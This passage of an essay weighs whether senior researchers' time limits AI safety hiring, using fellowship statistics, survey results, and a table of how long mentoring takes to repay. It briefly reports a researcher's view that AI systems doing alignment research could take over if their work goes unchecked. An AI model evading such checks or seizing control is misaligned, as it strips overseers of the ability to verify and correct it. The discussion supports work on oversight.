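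Selective hiring is weak evidence that senior staff are short of time. An employer with hundreds of applicants for one post will probably choose somebody experienced even if its senior staff have plenty of time to supervise. Employers may also tell candidates that nobody is available to supervise them because it is kinder than saying they weren't good enough.

### Empty places and missing posts

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also admit fewer people than they have room for. The unfilled places suggest a shortage of suitable applicants rather than mentors, but the two shortages are hard to separate. A mentor with two hours a week will turn down an applicant who needs six, and the programme will probably record this as a lack of good applicants. Reviewers with thousands of applications to read may also miss people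 who would have done well.

Kidd reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications to mentor at MATS are growing 2.2-fold a year and applications to be a fellow 1.8-fold. After two years at those rates, MATS would have 4.8 times as many applicants to mentor and 3.2 times as many applicants to be fellows. That doesn't look like a worsening shortage of mentors, although not everyone who applies to mentor is a senior expert.

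Kidd thinks the field's growth depends more on founders and field-builders, the people who start organisations and recruit and train others. He acknowledges that he is one of them. Marius Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that the field needed more organisations because existing ones were turning away too many good applicants. But founders of research organisations usually have to decide what to research, so founders and mentors are partly the same people. When a senior researcher leaves to start a new group, the old one also has fewer mentors.

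Headcount rules held back some of the larger organisations in the MATS interviews, so more senior time would not have helped them. In a surge, a chief executive could lift a headcount limit in an afternoon, but training a senior researcher takes years. An organisation may therefore face a different constraint in a surge than it does today.

An AI company can also move people it already employs into safety work. Besides research on new safety methods, it needs engineers to build those methods into its products and make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Companies mostly fill these jobs from their existing engineering teams, who already know the systems. These engineers may need little research mentoring. A researcher still has to tell them which methods are worth building and whether they worked, but could probably do that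 for many engineers.

### Managers, grantmakers and access to models

Research supervisors do not appear among the hardest people to hire in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025). The 38 leaders who responded had more trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. However, the survey seems to have covered policy work as well as technical research, so it is weak evidence of which staff a research lab would run short of.

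A lack of managers can also hold up research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a shortage of senior operations staff, who make sure a growing organisation can recruit, pay and house its employees. A good head of operations might let an organisation take on several more researchers, in which case they would be worth more than another senior scientist.

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* examined three years of AI safety vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board. Leadership posts most often combined management with operations, strategy or policy, and research skills were not very important. Job advertisements are firmer evidence than impressions of what employers want, but they don't show whether employers had trouble filling the posts.

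Money is less likely to limit the field as a whole, partly because so few people decide how to spend it. The review estimates that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. They give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year but still miss promising projects because they don't have time to consider them. Judging a research proposal takes some of the same skill as supervising research, so the shortage of grantmakers may partly reflect the shortage of senior people. However, one grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, thinks that even junior staff can help.

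Some research also needs access to the most advanced models. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI researcher David Krueger describes a widespread feeling that people have to join a company to work on such models. Access also varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do. A team that trains large models could easily run out of compute before it runs out of advice, but people in the interviews and surveys weren't asked to choose between the two.

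### Choosing the research and carrying it out

Much of the disagreement comes from treating research as one kind of work. MATS distinguishes "Connectors", who come up with new research agendas, "Iterators", who develop existing agendas through experiments, and "Amplifiers", who help teams grow. Most of the demand in late 2025 was for Iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experiments.

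A surge would make the choice of research matter more. Suppose a senior researcher spends a day working out that a project cannot succeed. That day saves four months of work if four people were about to spend a month on the project, and forty months if forty people were. A day spent fixing one person's code saves about the same amount however big the team is. Senior time therefore seems most likely to limit how well a team can choose directions and judge results. When running experiments and building tools, a team could run short of engineers, compute or approved posts before it runs short of senior time.

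AI labour could make this difference larger. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd describes what he considers the field's main strategy, which is to build AI systems that are safe and capable enough to speed up alignment research, so that work that would take people decades might take much less time. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving in 2024, told 80,000 Hours that checking everything these systems do would slow the work down, but not checking it would give them the power to take over. Cotra thinks a crucial step is to develop methods that would justify relying on the results. Until those methods exist, checking would take a lot of expert time.

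AI labour could also be the limiting resource. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, points out that no leading AI company has said what share of its AI labour it would move to safety at the critical time. If a company kept most of its AI agents on other work, its alignment researchers might have more good ideas than they could test.

*Industrializing a small field* (2026) recommends that AI safety funders get more senior time quickly by approaching established computer scientists and offering whole research groups money to change direction, rather than recruiting individuals into small programmes. The post's model is the engineer Vannevar Bush, who got money and authority from President Roosevelt during the Second World War and personally recruited a handful of leading academics, including the presidents of Harvard and MIT. They brought other scientists into war research.

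These professors already know how to supervise, and their postdocs could do much of the daily teaching. They would still have to learn which alignment problems matter, but a few existing experts could teach the group leaders this instead of teaching every junior. This should work best where the new problem is close to the old one. The post's example is the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, whose theory of cheaters who want to avoid detection is already used in research on verifying what AI developers do. If enough such people agreed to move, money could buy the field more senior time.

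### When should seniors stop mentoring?

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), argued that training people and helping a field grow are worth most early, and direct work on a danger is worth most later. People who start direct work too soon may choose the wrong problem, whereas new recruits can work on whatever turns out to matter. Ord thought it quite plausible that research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that an early hour spent on growth could produce a hundred hours of work. These figures are guesses, but they support having senior researchers mentor early and stop as the crisis approaches.

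Ord also suggested starting some research early, because some problems have to go through many stages in order and adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. He was least sure of this point.

In 2014, Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be at least 25 years away. Around the start of 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 2033 was a reasonable central estimate for AI that matches human abilities, with a 20% chance by 2028. If Kidd's estimates are right, the time for direct work may already have begun.

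People disagree about what a short deadline means for newcomers. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, argued that existing teams might not have time to do everything in sequence, so more research should happen in parallel, which takes more people. But *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* warns that many newcomers may not have enough research experience to make much difference if time is short.

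The same argument came up in the comments on Bergal (2026), *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. One commenter guessed that half of those who start on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems' research ability. Someone replied that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved, including some university students. The reply may be too optimistic about the average newcomer, because students who succeeded are easier to remember than those who drifted away.

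Asya Bergal, who funds training and recruitment at Coefficient Giving, thinks that many people now joining research and policy organisations would do more good by bringing others into the field. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, agrees that recruiting and training people is underrated and wants active researchers to spend more of their time on it. His support carries more weight than a funder's because researchers like him would have to give up the time.

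How late is too late depends on what the senior would otherwise be doing. In the earlier worked example, a newcomer took 15% of a senior's time for six months and repaid it after three. That calculation valued everyone's output equally. If seniors give up work that nobody else can do, the newcomer needs longer to repay them:

| Value of the senior's lost work, relative to the same amount of routine work | Time for a newcomer to repay the mentoring |
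|---|---|
| Equal | 3 months |
| Twice as much | 6 months |
| Three times as much | 7.5 months |
| Five times as much | 10.5 months |

With eight months left, the newcomer is worth taking on in the first three cases but not in the last. A newcomer who learns just as fast but needs only 5% of the senior's time would make up for the lost senior work in five months, even in the case where that work is most valuable. Employers therefore have reason to become more selective as a deadline approaches, but this leaves the field short of mentors if the deadline turns out to be years away.

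A team should stop taking on newcomers before it stops helping those it already has. In this example, a newcomer after five months does half as much as a senior and needs only one more month of mentoring, so withdrawing help then would be a waste. Seniors must also keep choosing what people work on and checking the results, and this work will probably matter more as the crisis gets closer.

The calculation assumes that an hour of mentoring takes an hour away from research. Hobbhahn (2022) asked effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good, *What is the right ratio between mentorship and direct work for senior EAs?* One person replied that many researchers can manage only two to five hours of hard thinking a day, so they could mentor in the remaining time without losing much. That may be true of a first fellow, but nearly all the MATS mentors surveyed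 expected an additional fellow to take time from their own projects. Another reply warned that extra meetings can be disruptive for someone who has few, and that handing over simple tasks is surprisingly hard. Hobbhahn had hoped to find a proper study of the question, but nobody pointed him to one.

Nobody knows when a crisis would come, so it would be risky for every senior to stop mentoring on the same date. Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues that uncertainty this deep should affect how people plan their work as a group. Some seniors could stop taking on newcomers now while others continue. Seniors also don't always have to choose between mentoring and urgent research. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that urgent research also builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if there is more time. For example, a senior who does urgent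 research with two juniors is also training them.

### What data would settle the question?

A fellowship could test whether its mentors have time to spare by choosing at random which of the mentors who want another fellow get one, and giving some of the rest extra compute or money of the same value. Outside researchers would judge all the work without knowing which group it came from. The mentors had time to spare if an extra fellow added a lot and the other fellows' work didn't suffer, but not if the others' work got worse. With 50 mentors in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences larger than about half the usual spread between mentors, so it might need several cohorts.

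Employers could learn something with much less effort by recording why they turned down each candidate who met their standard, whether for lack of supervision, money, compute or an approved post. They could also check whether junior hiring changes after a senior researcher joins or goes on long leave. If a team regularly hires juniors soon after a new senior arrives, a shortage of supervision was probably limiting its hiring.

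Senior alignment researchers could also record, for a few weeks, how many hours they spend teaching, checking other people's work, choosing projects and doing their own research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* ends with a list of information its author wishes organisations would publish, including a current count of the people in the field and evidence on whether it has enough leaders. The list omits the hours supervisors spend on each newcomer, which are needed to work out how many people a given number of seniors could train.
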